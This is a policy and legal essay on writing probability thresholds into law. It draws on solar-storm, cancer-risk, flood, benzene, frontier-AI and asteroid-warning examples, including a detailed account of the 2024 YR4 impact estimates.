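# Using Expert Surveys, Public Surveys and Forecasting Markets to Set Off Legal Rules

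## What a probability trigger is and why deep uncertainty complicates it

A probability trigger is a rule that imposes a legal consequence when the estimated probability of a defined event reaches a stated level. For example, a hypothetical law could require grid operators to keep spare transformers if the chance that a solar storm blacks out the national grid for a week within ten years is at least 5%. Such a rule lets a legislature act before any harm occurs. It also settles in advance how much risk justifies action, so officials don't have to debate this again with each new warning. Public bodies already use probabilities in roughly this way for asteroids, nuclear waste and endangered species, and could do the same for advanced AI. But the probability can be hard to estimate. In the solar storm example, there are no known cases of a whole country being blacked out for a week from which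 to calculate it.

### The parts of a trigger

The one-sentence version is too thin to enforce. It has an event, a time horizon, a level (the 5%) and a consequence. Its drafter has not named anyone to supply the estimate, has not chosen an aggregation rule (the formula that turns many people's probabilities into one number), and has not decided when the duty ends. A fuller version might look like this:

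| Part | In the solar-storm rule | Trouble if the drafter leaves it vague |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A solar storm cuts power to at least half the country's customers for seven days or more | Forecasters estimate different things |
| Time horizon | Ten years from the date of the estimate | Almost anything becomes likely, given long enough |
| Level | 5% | Officials decide case by case what counts as high |
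| Source of the estimate | Fifteen specialists whom the energy regulator appoints | Each side brings its own forecaster |
| Aggregation rule | The median of their answers | The same answers support opposite results |
| Consequence | Operators must keep spare transformers | The number is only information |
| Switching off | The duty lapses once the estimate has stayed below 3% for two years | The duty outlives the risk, or flickers as the estimate wobbles around 5% |

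A drafter who lengthens the time horizon but keeps the same probability level makes the rule much easier to set off. A steady yearly chance of 0.51% comes to 5% over ten years and about 23% over fifty.

Aid agencies already use similar triggers, releasing money for early action when the forecast of a flood or heatwave passes a threshold. *Forecast-based Action*, a review of pilot schemes, lists seven trigger components: probability, magnitude, hazard, action, cost, effect and organisation. Hazard and magnitude make up what a lawyer would call the event. The table above omits cost and effect because a legislature has to consider them earlier, when it picks the level.

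By June 2025, national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had activated five of the simplified protocols that the IFRC, their international federation, was piloting. The hazard arrived in three of the five cases. A trigger should sometimes fire before events that do not happen, since even when a 5% estimate is accurate, about nineteen in twenty such events will not occur. It is more telling that the societies found setting thresholds and analysing past impacts the hardest parts of the template, even though they were working with floods and cold waves, which have a historical record.

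### Frequencies, models and judgments

A rule can use three kinds of probability. Observed frequencies come from counting past events, as when an insurer looks up accidents among similar drivers. Model calculations come from applying a theory of how the event happens to measurements. People's judgments are used when someone has to give a number and can't get it from a count or a theory.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, draw nearly the same distinctions and use asteroids as an example of combining counting with theory. Nobody has observed an impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones from the relation between size and frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests, combined with some physics, then indicate how big an impact would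 have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. An event without precedent can therefore have a calculable probability if it belongs to a purely physical system.

For most of the unprecedented events that worry legislators, a probability has to come from judgment, because it can't be found by counting past cases or by calculation. There are no past cases to count, and borrowing a count from similar events requires agreement about which events are similar. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Calculation fails too, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no accepted theory covers either.

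The solar storm is an intermediate case. Physicists can count storms and engineers can model currents in transformers, but whether repair crews would need three days or ten is largely a matter of opinion. Because the final number depends on the repair time, it is also a judgment, even if no other input is based on opinion.

### Deep uncertainty

Researchers call this condition deep uncertainty. Stanley (2025), in *Astrolabes for the Anthropocene?*, finds that legal scholars have studied it little. The paper gives a definition used by climate researchers, in which deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that connect causes to outcomes, the probability distributions for the quantities in those models, or how to value the outcomes. Stanley notes that disagreement over models and probabilities concerns knowledge, while disagreement over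 value is normative. For drafting a trigger, it is simpler to leave values out and define deep uncertainty as a state in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the model or the probabilities that describe an outcome.

The disagreements can be very large. Bamber and Aspinall asked twelve specialists how much the Greenland ice sheet would add to sea level this century. Each gave an amount that they thought the true figure had a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, reports that these amounts ran from 15 cm to 120 cm. The highest estimate would trigger a rule that applied once the chance of more than a metre reached 5%, while the lowest would fall far short of that threshold.

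Estimates of AI risk show the same pattern. In a 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that have since been resolved. A rule with a 5% threshold would therefore impose a duty if it used the experts' upper quartile, but not if it used their median.

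### Whether such uncertainty can be measured

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, argues that standard cost-benefit analysis fails under deep uncertainty. The method multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results, so it needs probabilities that analysts can estimate with reasonable confidence. Analysts often lack that confidence about catastrophes, and the danger is that agencies then give catastrophes little weight in the analysis.

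Suppose, in Farber's example, that one model of a decision predicts $1 billion of expected harm and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody can say how likely either model is to be right. An official can still weigh them with a method called α-maxmin:

value = α × (worst case) + (1 − α) × (best case)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses pessimism. Leaving risk aversion aside, an α of 0.7 gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1, or $7.3 billion of harm to set against the benefits. α works like a probability in the arithmetic, but an official picks it openly as a measure of caution, and no expert has to vouch for it. Someone whom Farber persuades completely would write a different kind of rule, because the formula contains no estimated probability to compare with a trigger level.

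Farber was criticising the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. That version is now in force again. It lets agencies present scenarios without likelihoods when scientific uncertainty is very large, but does not explain how to build or use them. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*, Farber proposed that an agency should state plainly when it cannot quantify a likelihood with reasonable confidence, and still set out the credible evidence. OMB issued a new circular in November 2023. An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) directed OMB to revoke it, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) confirms that OMB did so in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text.

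Cooke takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that people invoke deep uncertainty to avoid measuring a person's beliefs, which can be measured through choices between bets. For example, a forecaster might choose between a bet that pays $10,000 if the blackout happens and some number of tickets in a hundred-ticket draw for the same sum. A forecaster who prefers the blackout bet to four tickets, but prefers six tickets to the blackout bet, has a probability of about 5%. As long as the forecaster's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, this probability exists and is unique, whether or not the event has ever happened. Cooke therefore considers the complaint that "we don't know the probability" confused, because a subjective probability describes a person and not the world. Economists who hold that uncertainty defies probability often cite Frank Knight's 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty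 and Profit*. In Cooke's view, they overlook a later passage in which Knight offers "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty.

On this account, some uncertainty that seems deep is "shallow uncertainty", which comes from undefined terms and disappears when somebody defines them. Two forecasters who give different probabilities for "a major blackout" may mean different things by the phrase.

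A legislature also doesn't have to accept stated beliefs untested. Cooke would first test experts on questions from their own field whose answers the tester knows. In one panel, thirteen information-security experts each gave ranges that should have contained the true value nine times in ten. Over ten questions, the best expert's ranges contained it nine times and the worst expert's once. The test mostly measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

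Cooke and Farber disagree less than they seem to, since Cooke shows that a number can be obtained and Farber doubts that an analysis should rely on it. The main question is whether a good score on answerable questions is evidence about unanswerable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is not. They argue that if a forecaster with a good record on elections predicts that aliens will land within a year, that record does not make the prediction more credible.

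They also make a statistical argument. Suppose one forecaster is perfect and another is perfect except for never going below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart by a standard scoring rule. But if both answer the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, by a rough calculation about a thousand questions would be enough. A legislature could therefore, in principle, screen out people who exaggerate small risks. The objection about elections and aliens would still apply, because the settled questions used for screening would be about other rare events, and Cooke's tests do not solve that problem.

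Lohn (2026) makes a different objection in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, that a single probability hides how much of it is ignorance. If three sides of a six-sided die are visible, one with a star and two blank, the probability of a star based on those sides is 1/3. But the evidence positively supports a star on only one of the six sides, so what Lohn calls the Belief is 1/6. It rules out a star on two sides, so the Plausibility is 4/6. A duty that applies at 25% or above would be triggered by the probability or the Plausibility, but not by the Belief.

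One group of worried forecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%. Lohn points out that this could mean 25% certainty that it will happen and 75% that it will not, or only 0.1% certainty that it will and 0.3% that it will not, with the rest ignorance. A trigger set at 5% would fire in either case.

Cooke's paper contains a partial answer. Belief functions, the family of methods that includes Lohn's measures, were prominent in AI research in the 1980s and then faded. In a count of terms from the field's main conference on uncertainty, "Bayes", the label for ordinary subjective probability, rose from 26% in 1985 to 97% in 2012. These figures track usage and don't establish which approach was right. A drafter who wants one number in the statute can still follow Lohn's practical suggestion to ask every forecaster how strong the evidence is on each side.

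### Whose judgment

If only judgment is available, the rule has to name whose judgment counts. One option is to ask experts, through either a survey or a structured panel. An expert survey is a questionnaire sent to many specialists, who reply alone and usually once. A structured panel is a small group whose members the organisers choose, train, give shared evidence and question under a written protocol. Elicitation is the process of getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities.

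A legislature could also survey a representative sample of the public. Respondents can say how likely they think an event is, or how much risk they would accept.

The remaining candidate is a forecasting market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of a blackout trades at 7 cents, an official can read the price as a 7% probability. Superforecasters can trade in such markets or give their estimates directly.

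### How likely, and how likely is too likely

The 5% in the solar-storm rule is a judgment about how much risk is tolerable, not a forecast. A physicist can put the chance at 4%, but whether 4% is tolerable depends on what the transformers cost, who pays for them and how much people mind a week without power. Cooke and Farber agree on little else, but both separate this judgment from the estimate. Cooke thinks that unknown states of the physical world call for probabilities and that policy choices do not, at least for the person making them. Farber wants elected or appointed officials to make the value judgments directly, because technical analysis by experts can conceal them.

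American agencies work under a similar division. The May 2025 executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* requires federal employees to document uncertainties and be open about how likely their scenarios are, but it does not apply to the non-scientific aspects of a decision. As a warning, the order cites a case in which the National Marine Fisheries Service relied on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale that it thought "very likely" wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the agency's resulting opinion.

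The agency had put its caution into the estimate, but in a trigger, caution belongs in the probability level that sets off the duty. If a legislature lowers that level from 5% to 2%, an honest estimate of 3% sets off the duty, and anyone can see how cautious the rule is and argue about it. If forecasters instead raise their estimate from 3% to 5%, they set off the duty under the original level, but outsiders cannot tell why.

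## Deciding whether a number belongs in the rule

A legislature can act on a risk without writing a probability into the statute. In the solar-storm example, the duty to keep spare transformers could start when the chance of a week-long blackout reaches 5%, or when the energy regulator finds that chance "significant". It could instead apply to every operator that runs more than fifty high-voltage transformers above a certain latitude, where storms drive the strongest currents. This last version is a proxy trigger, which uses something measurable to stand in for the risk.

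| Drafting choice | Predictability | Fit with the risk | Who holds discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability ("at least 5%") | High once an estimate exists, low before that | Close, if the estimate is any good | Whoever makes the estimate |
| Verbal standard ("significant", "unreasonable", "likely") | Low until the agency and the courts have decided some cases | Can be very close, because officials look at each case | The agency, then the judges who review its work |
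| Proxy ("more than fifty transformers") | High, because operators can check for themselves | Loosens as technology changes | The drafter at first, then whoever may update the proxy |

None of the three eliminates discretion, even though a numerical threshold appears to. An estimator who knows the threshold is 5% also knows whether an estimate of 6% will set off the rule, and that knowledge can influence the estimate. The numerical rules that have worked in American law all require the estimator to use a fixed method.

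### One in a million

Congress used a verbal standard for hazardous air pollutants before it tried a numerical one. From 1970, the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit these pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, that seemed to require zero emissions, which would have closed whole industries. The agency regulated seven pollutants in twenty years.

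The 1990 amendments split the job into two phases. EPA first sets standards based on what the cleaner plants in an industry already achieve. It then has eight years to examine the risk that remains, in a phase it calls the residual risk program. Under section 112(f)(2), the EPA administrator "shall promulgate standards" for sources of known, probable or possible human carcinogens if the first standards do not bring "lifetime excess cancer risks to the individual most exposed to emissions" below "one in one million".

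EPA calculates this risk rather than polling people about it. Its analysts estimate a plant's emissions, model how the wind spreads them, and find the concentration the most exposed person breathes. They multiply that concentration by a potency figure, which is the extra lifetime risk for each microgram per cubic metre of air. If the potency is 5 in a million and the concentration is 0.4 micrograms per cubic metre, the risk is 2 in a million and the plant is above the threshold.

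Nobody could check an estimate of one extra cancer case per million people by counting cases, because roughly four in ten Americans get cancer at some point and the extra case would never show up in the records. The potency figure usually comes from workers or laboratory animals with much higher exposures, and analysts extrapolate to lower exposures by convention. But the method meets a minimum requirement for a legal trigger, because two teams that apply it to the same data will get about the same result.

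Crossing the one-in-a-million line triggers a review but leaves EPA discretion over the outcome, so it has a smaller effect than the text suggests. The new standards must provide the old "ample margin of safety", and Congress expressly left EPA's 1989 interpretation of that phrase unchanged. Under its precedents, EPA regards a risk of up to 100 in a million as "presumptively acceptable", as Casebriefsco's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* explains. In that case, EPA found that nobody near a group of chemical plants faced a higher risk than this and kept the existing standards. The environmental group challenged the decision and lost. Health advocates want one in a million to settle whether a risk is significant, but EPA has resisted, according to *Control of Hazardous Air Pollution*.

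Another provision in the U.S. Code uses the same figure to determine when regulation can end. EPA may take a category of sources off its list if none of them exposes anyone to a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million.

### The 1% flood

The flood rule's consequence follows much more automatically. The U.S. Code section *Flood insurance purchase and compliance requirements and escrow accounts* bars federal agencies from approving money to buy or build in an area with "special flood hazards" unless the building has flood insurance. Regulated lenders face a matching ban on mortgages for uninsured buildings there. The rule applies wherever federal flood insurance is sold.

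The statute describes a special flood hazard area in words, and the regulations of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) add the number. They define it as land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year. A 1% annual chance amounts to about a 26% chance of at least one flood over a thirty-year mortgage. FEMA's engineers fit a curve to records of past river flows, extend it to the 1% flood, use a hydraulic model to work out which land the water would cover, and draw the boundary on a map.

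A lender only has to look at FEMA's flood map. A homeowner can argue that the house stands higher than FEMA thinks, but never argues about the probability itself. EPA does something similar when it turns a cancer risk into an emission limit that a plant can check by measuring at the stack. In both systems, the agency handles the probability and gives the people who must comply a requirement they can check.

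These are good precedents for putting a number in the law, but weaker ones for getting the number from people's judgments, because both rest on measurements and an agreed model. The closest American precedent for relying on judgments is the nuclear waste cut-off of a one-in-100-million chance per year, where experts had to judge the chance of a volcano.

### What "significant" turned out to mean

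Verbal standards are far more common than numerical ones. Species law, for example, depends on whether a harm is "likely". The U.S. Supreme Court's best-known treatment of such a standard is its 1980 ruling in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene decision.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA's policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as feasible. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment".

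Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality (the largest group of justices on the winning side, but short of a majority), read those words as a threshold requirement that OSHA find a significant risk before it regulates. The agency had the burden of showing that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million "at least more likely than not" posed such a risk. OSHA lost because it had made no such finding.

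This test contains two probabilities. The worker's chance of dying has to be big enough to count as significant, and the agency only has to be more than 50% confident that it is that big. A drafter who faces deep uncertainty can use the same structure and ask whether it is more likely than not that the chance of a blackout exceeds 5%.

The plurality gave two examples for the size of the first probability. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer is clearly not significant, it said. But a sensible person could easily see a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes that contain 2% benzene as significant, and try to reduce it. The plurality said the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket", and that the agency should decide, in the first instance, what counts as significant.

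The two examples differ by a factor of a million, so the plurality left the agency wide discretion. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability. It could rely on the "best available evidence" and use cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests below the exposure limit, and tighten the limit later if the results were bad. The plurality expressly declined to suggest what findings would have been enough.

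An industry witness had testified to OSHA that, even on the most conservative extrapolation, current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, which is half the risk the plurality gave as an example of one worth acting on. OSHA could have accepted the estimate and argued that the risk was significant. Instead it rejected the estimate, reasoning that because nobody could quantify the benefits precisely, it had to choose the most protective limit. In 1987 the agency issued the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with a quantitative risk assessment.

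The case also shows how little a verbal standard can settle. Only three justices signed the passage with the two examples, and four dissented. Justice Powell thought the agency also had to show a reasonable relation between costs and benefits. Justice Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the provision on toxic substances gave "absolutely no indication where on the continuum of relative safety" to draw the line, and that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its own choice to an official. A risk level set in the statute would largely answer that objection, because the legislature would have chosen how much risk is too much.

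### AI law counts operations and revenue

Laws on advanced AI have so far not used probabilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice under the Act also calls for developers to forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue test for its main duties.

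Revenue and the number of operations used in training are very predictable proxies. A developer knows its revenue, and before training starts it can work out the operations from the number of chips and the length of the run. But these proxies track danger only loosely. If a company finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the law may no longer cover the model even though it is just as dangerous. The EU partly addresses this by letting a developer argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question, and by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating its value.

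Size only decides who is covered. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, and most such frameworks contain capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which gives an industry body's view, presents thresholds as the point at which a model needs deeper inspection and sometimes heightened safeguards. The law therefore uses two proxies in sequence, first size and then the capability thresholds that the developer writes.

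Some of these thresholds are hard to measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected the ones for hacking. Magic, an AI company, set one of its thresholds at the point where a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new "zero-days" (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) by at least a factor of ten. Google's threshold was "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This is effectively a verbal standard, and Google decides what counts as sufficient and severe.

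*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. With wording this loose, a violation could be very hard to prove.

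### Should the probability replace the proxy?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, set out the argument that most later work responds to. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. For example, it might require that an AI system add no more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. Such a threshold is more principled than a capability threshold, because people care about capabilities only as a route to damage, but it is harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide what to do with a model.

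Suppose a regulator will accept a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack (all numbers here are invented). Analysts think that 200 criminal groups want to carry one out and that each has a 0.01% chance of succeeding in a given year, for a total of about 2%. A model that raises each group's chance to 0.015% would bring the total to about 3%, the most the regulator will accept. The capability threshold should therefore be the test result that indicates attackers will succeed 50% more often. Inferring the success rate from a test result is the weak step, but under this scheme analysts do it publicly and in advance, and don't have to repeat it under commercial pressure each time a model is ready for release.

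EPA and FEMA work in much the same order. The difference is that they have an agreed method for the upstream number.

Developers have mostly skipped the first step, defining how much risk they would tolerate, and every company in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, likewise finds that capability thresholds are the most common kind. It also gives a useful standard for any risk threshold: several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it.

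Governments had not settled the question either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in late 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, starting from the premise that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

In 2026 the argument has shifted to whether anyone can produce the number. In their January paper, Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can see when a model is getting close to one. They propose using Bayesian networks to estimate harm. These are diagrams in which each factor, such as the quality of an AI-written phishing email, has a probability that depends on the factors feeding into it. New test results then update the estimate. Their worked example is phishing, which is an easier case than the catastrophes that worry legislators most because it happens all the time and leaves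 plenty of data.

By September, the findings were less optimistic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reported no consensus on what counts as the state of the art in AI risk modelling, even though the EU's code of practice calls for developers to use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also found no stable scientific consensus, and attributed this to the pace of technological change.

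Comparisons with older industries are of limited help. American aviation rules, for instance, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. No manufacturer could test that, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so engineers list the ways parts can fail, measure how often each part does, and combine the rates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that this method transfers badly to general-purpose AI because nobody can list in advance the ways such a system might fail in open-ended use. An OECD article on the 2025 AI Action Summit, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has a section on the same difficulty headed "Beware the analogy".

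The order that Koessler and colleagues proposed still looks right for AI. They said risk thresholds could play a more direct part if estimates become more reliable, but so far nobody has shown that the estimates have improved.

### A test for the drafter

Before putting a probability in a rule, a drafter can ask four things.

1. Would a second team, with the same evidence and instructions, land on the same side of the level? For a judged probability, the drafter can find out by convening two panels before the bill passes.
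2. Does anything measurable track the risk, and will it still do so in five years? Benzene in the air will go on causing leukaemia at the same rate. The link between training operations and danger is already loosening.
3. What happens if the trigger fires by mistake? A rough number is good enough to start a review, as in the Clean Air Act, but a ban needs a much better one.
4. What evidence would move the estimate? If nobody can name any, the estimate will never switch the duty on or off for a good reason.

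A probability is better than a proxy when two teams would agree on the probability and nothing measurable tracks the risk well. Floods come close to meeting both conditions. Height above the river is easy to measure, but it predicts flooding badly unless someone also models the river. A probability is false precision when the trigger level falls within the range over which competent people disagree and the consequence is serious. A 5% trigger for human extinction from AI would be falsely precise, as would one at 4% or 6%, because estimates in the 2022 tournament ranged from well below 5% to well above it.

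Whether the solar-storm rule should use a 5% trigger depends on whether different panels' estimates would fall on the same side of it. If two panels gave medians of 8% and 11%, the trigger would be sound, because both are well above 5%. If they gave 4% and 7%, the duty would depend on which panel the regulator appointed. In that case, the legislature could let the estimate trigger only an engineering study. Or it could ask both panels how much each extra spare transformer would shorten a blackout, and write a required number of spares into the law.

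## Defining the event to be forecast

A rule has to define the event precisely enough that everyone who gives a number is forecasting the same thing. Suppose two panels put the chance that a solar storm causes a week-long blackout at 4% and 7%. Their numbers may differ only because one panel counts a blackout as over when the power first comes back and the other when it stays on.

The rule must say when the time window starts as well as how long it lasts. If the ten years run from the date of each estimate, the probability stays constant as long as the danger does. If they run from the date the law passed, the estimate shrinks each year as less of the window remains, and the duty eventually lapses even though storms are just as likely. The rule also needs a numerical threshold for severity, such as half the country's customers losing power, and must say whether the same customers have to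 be without power for all seven days. Someone must also be able to tell afterwards whether the event happened. The rule could name the energy regulator's outage log as the record and give the regulator ninety days to decide whether a storm caused the outage, since a cyberattack could hit the grid on the same night.

The forecaster also needs to know whether to assume that the law will take effect. Spare transformers make a long blackout less likely, so someone who expects the law to require them will give a lower probability. The simplest instruction is to assume that the law will not take effect, though this creates other problems.

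### The asteroid criteria

The international criteria for asteroid warnings come closest to a complete trigger. Two bodies set up on a UN recommendation apply them. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories with the centres that calculate orbits, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that would have to deflect an asteroid. The two bodies agreed on three steps in 2017, and SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* gives the reasons for each threshold.

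| Step | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Above 1% | Above 10 m | None stated | IAWN issues a warning, which the UN passes to governments |
| Preparation on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years | Emergency planning begins |
| Mission planning | Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years | SMPAG starts to plan space missions |

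The 1% level is a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. Preparation on the ground starts at 10%, when astronomers can work out a useful "risk corridor", the strip of the Earth's surface where the object could land. The 20-metre minimum is low because an asteroid of about 18 metres had surprising effects when it exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

The rule gives an equivalent brightness for each size, because a telescope may at first measure only brightness. The equivalent for 50 metres assumes a dark surface that reflects only 3% of the light, so the rule is unlikely to miss a large, dark asteroid because it looks small.

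The event is easy to settle, since the asteroid either hits or misses on the predicted date. But unlike the solar-storm rule, the criteria don't specify whose estimate counts when the centres that calculate orbits disagree, or when a warning ends.

The criteria also don't bind any government. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) presented them to a UN subcommittee as "proposed criteria". In the report, IAWN "shall" warn, but SMPAG only "should" start planning. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) point out in *Enabling planetary defense* that nobody can enforce either body's recommendations.

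SMPAG's legal working group tentatively concluded that, under general international law, states should share what they know about a threat but have no duty to help each other in any particular way (SMPAG, 2021). A state that gives a diligently estimated probability in good faith is not liable under international law if the asteroid misses, even if others spent money because of the warning. A lawsuit in a national court is still possible, so a drafter who wants candid forecasts could include protection for forecasters in the statute.

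### The case of 2024 YR4

The criteria had their first real use in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. Centres at NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), along with the NEODyS centre in Italy, calculated its orbit independently. They first put the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 at about 0.05%.

Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reconstructed the following weeks for NASA from interviews and some 900 emails. Around 22 January the centres estimated the chance of impact at 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89%, so a rule with a 1% threshold would have been close to taking effect if it used the highest estimate, but only halfway there if it used the lowest. On 27 January all three centres agreed that the chance had passed 1%.

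Two days later IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a 1.3% chance of impact and a size of 40 to 90 metres. It was the network's first warning outside an exercise. The UN's space office sent the warning to member states on 30 January, and by then NASA had notified other US agencies, as one of its directives requires.

The estimate seemed to call for mission planning as well. The size range straddled 50 metres, but the asteroid was about six times as bright as the minimum for planning. SMPAG met on 31 January and again on 5 February, when the chance was 1.6%, and both times decided it was too early to act. More observations were due before the asteroid faded from view in April, and waiting for them would cause little delay. Borzych calls the planning thresholds "recommended guidance and not prescriptive directives". If a statute had made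 them binding, the agencies would have had to start planning about three weeks before the danger disappeared.

IAWN's steering committee dealt with the missing end point on 4 February. According to *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), IAWN would issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to observe. In that last case, governments might have had to wait until 2028 for a better estimate.

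The estimates peaked on 18 February at 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) and 2.3% (NEODyS). They had fallen below 1% by 20 or 21 February (official accounts differ). On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000.

In March 2025 observations by the James Webb Space Telescope narrowed the estimate of the asteroid's size to 60 metres, give or take 7, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*. By June the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon had risen to 4.3%, higher than its chance of hitting Earth had ever been. This set off nothing, because the criteria cover only impacts on Earth. IAWN's *22nd Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2026) confirmed that possible impacts on other bodies need no formal alert, though a threat to people there might change that.

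Webb observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, and NASA (2026) then ruled out an impact on the Moon too. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km from the lunar surface. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) also excludes any impact on Earth for the next hundred years.

### Why the estimate rose before it collapsed

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes the rise and sudden fall in the chance of impact as a well-understood pattern. Astronomers calculate the region where the asteroid could be on the possible impact date, and the chance of impact depends on how much of that region Earth fills. Suppose, to simplify, that the region is a line 1.3 million km long with every point equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so the chance is 1%. New observations then cut the line to a third of its length.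 The chance triples to 3% if the shorter line still includes Earth and drops to zero if it doesn't.

A rising estimate does not mean that the next one will be higher. In the example, the shorter line has a one-in-three chance of including Earth, and a third of 3% is 1%, so the average of the possible new estimates equals the old one. If astronomers expected the estimate to rise on average, they should already have raised it. IAWN said in its first notice that the chance could climb to a couple of tens of percent by April but would more likely fall back below 1%.

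IAWN had reported a 1.3% chance of impact, which the observations supported. Accurate warnings at that level usually end in a miss, so the miss did not make this one a false alarm. The asteroid stayed on much the same course throughout, and only people's knowledge of it changed.

Checking such figures by counting hits and misses would take too long. IAWN treats a 1% chance for an asteroid of this size as a once-in-fifty-years event, and at that rate it would take 5,000 years to collect a hundred warnings, with one expected impact. (Warnings should become more frequent as new telescopes find many more asteroids, but the risk of an impact will not rise.) Better evidence comes from the positions that the same calculations predict, which astronomers can check. The last orbit from 2025 had the asteroid passing Earth in 2032 at 269,000 km along one axis, give or take 23,000 km. The 2026 observations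 changed this to about 280,600 km, a shift of about half the stated error.

### Events that nobody can settle

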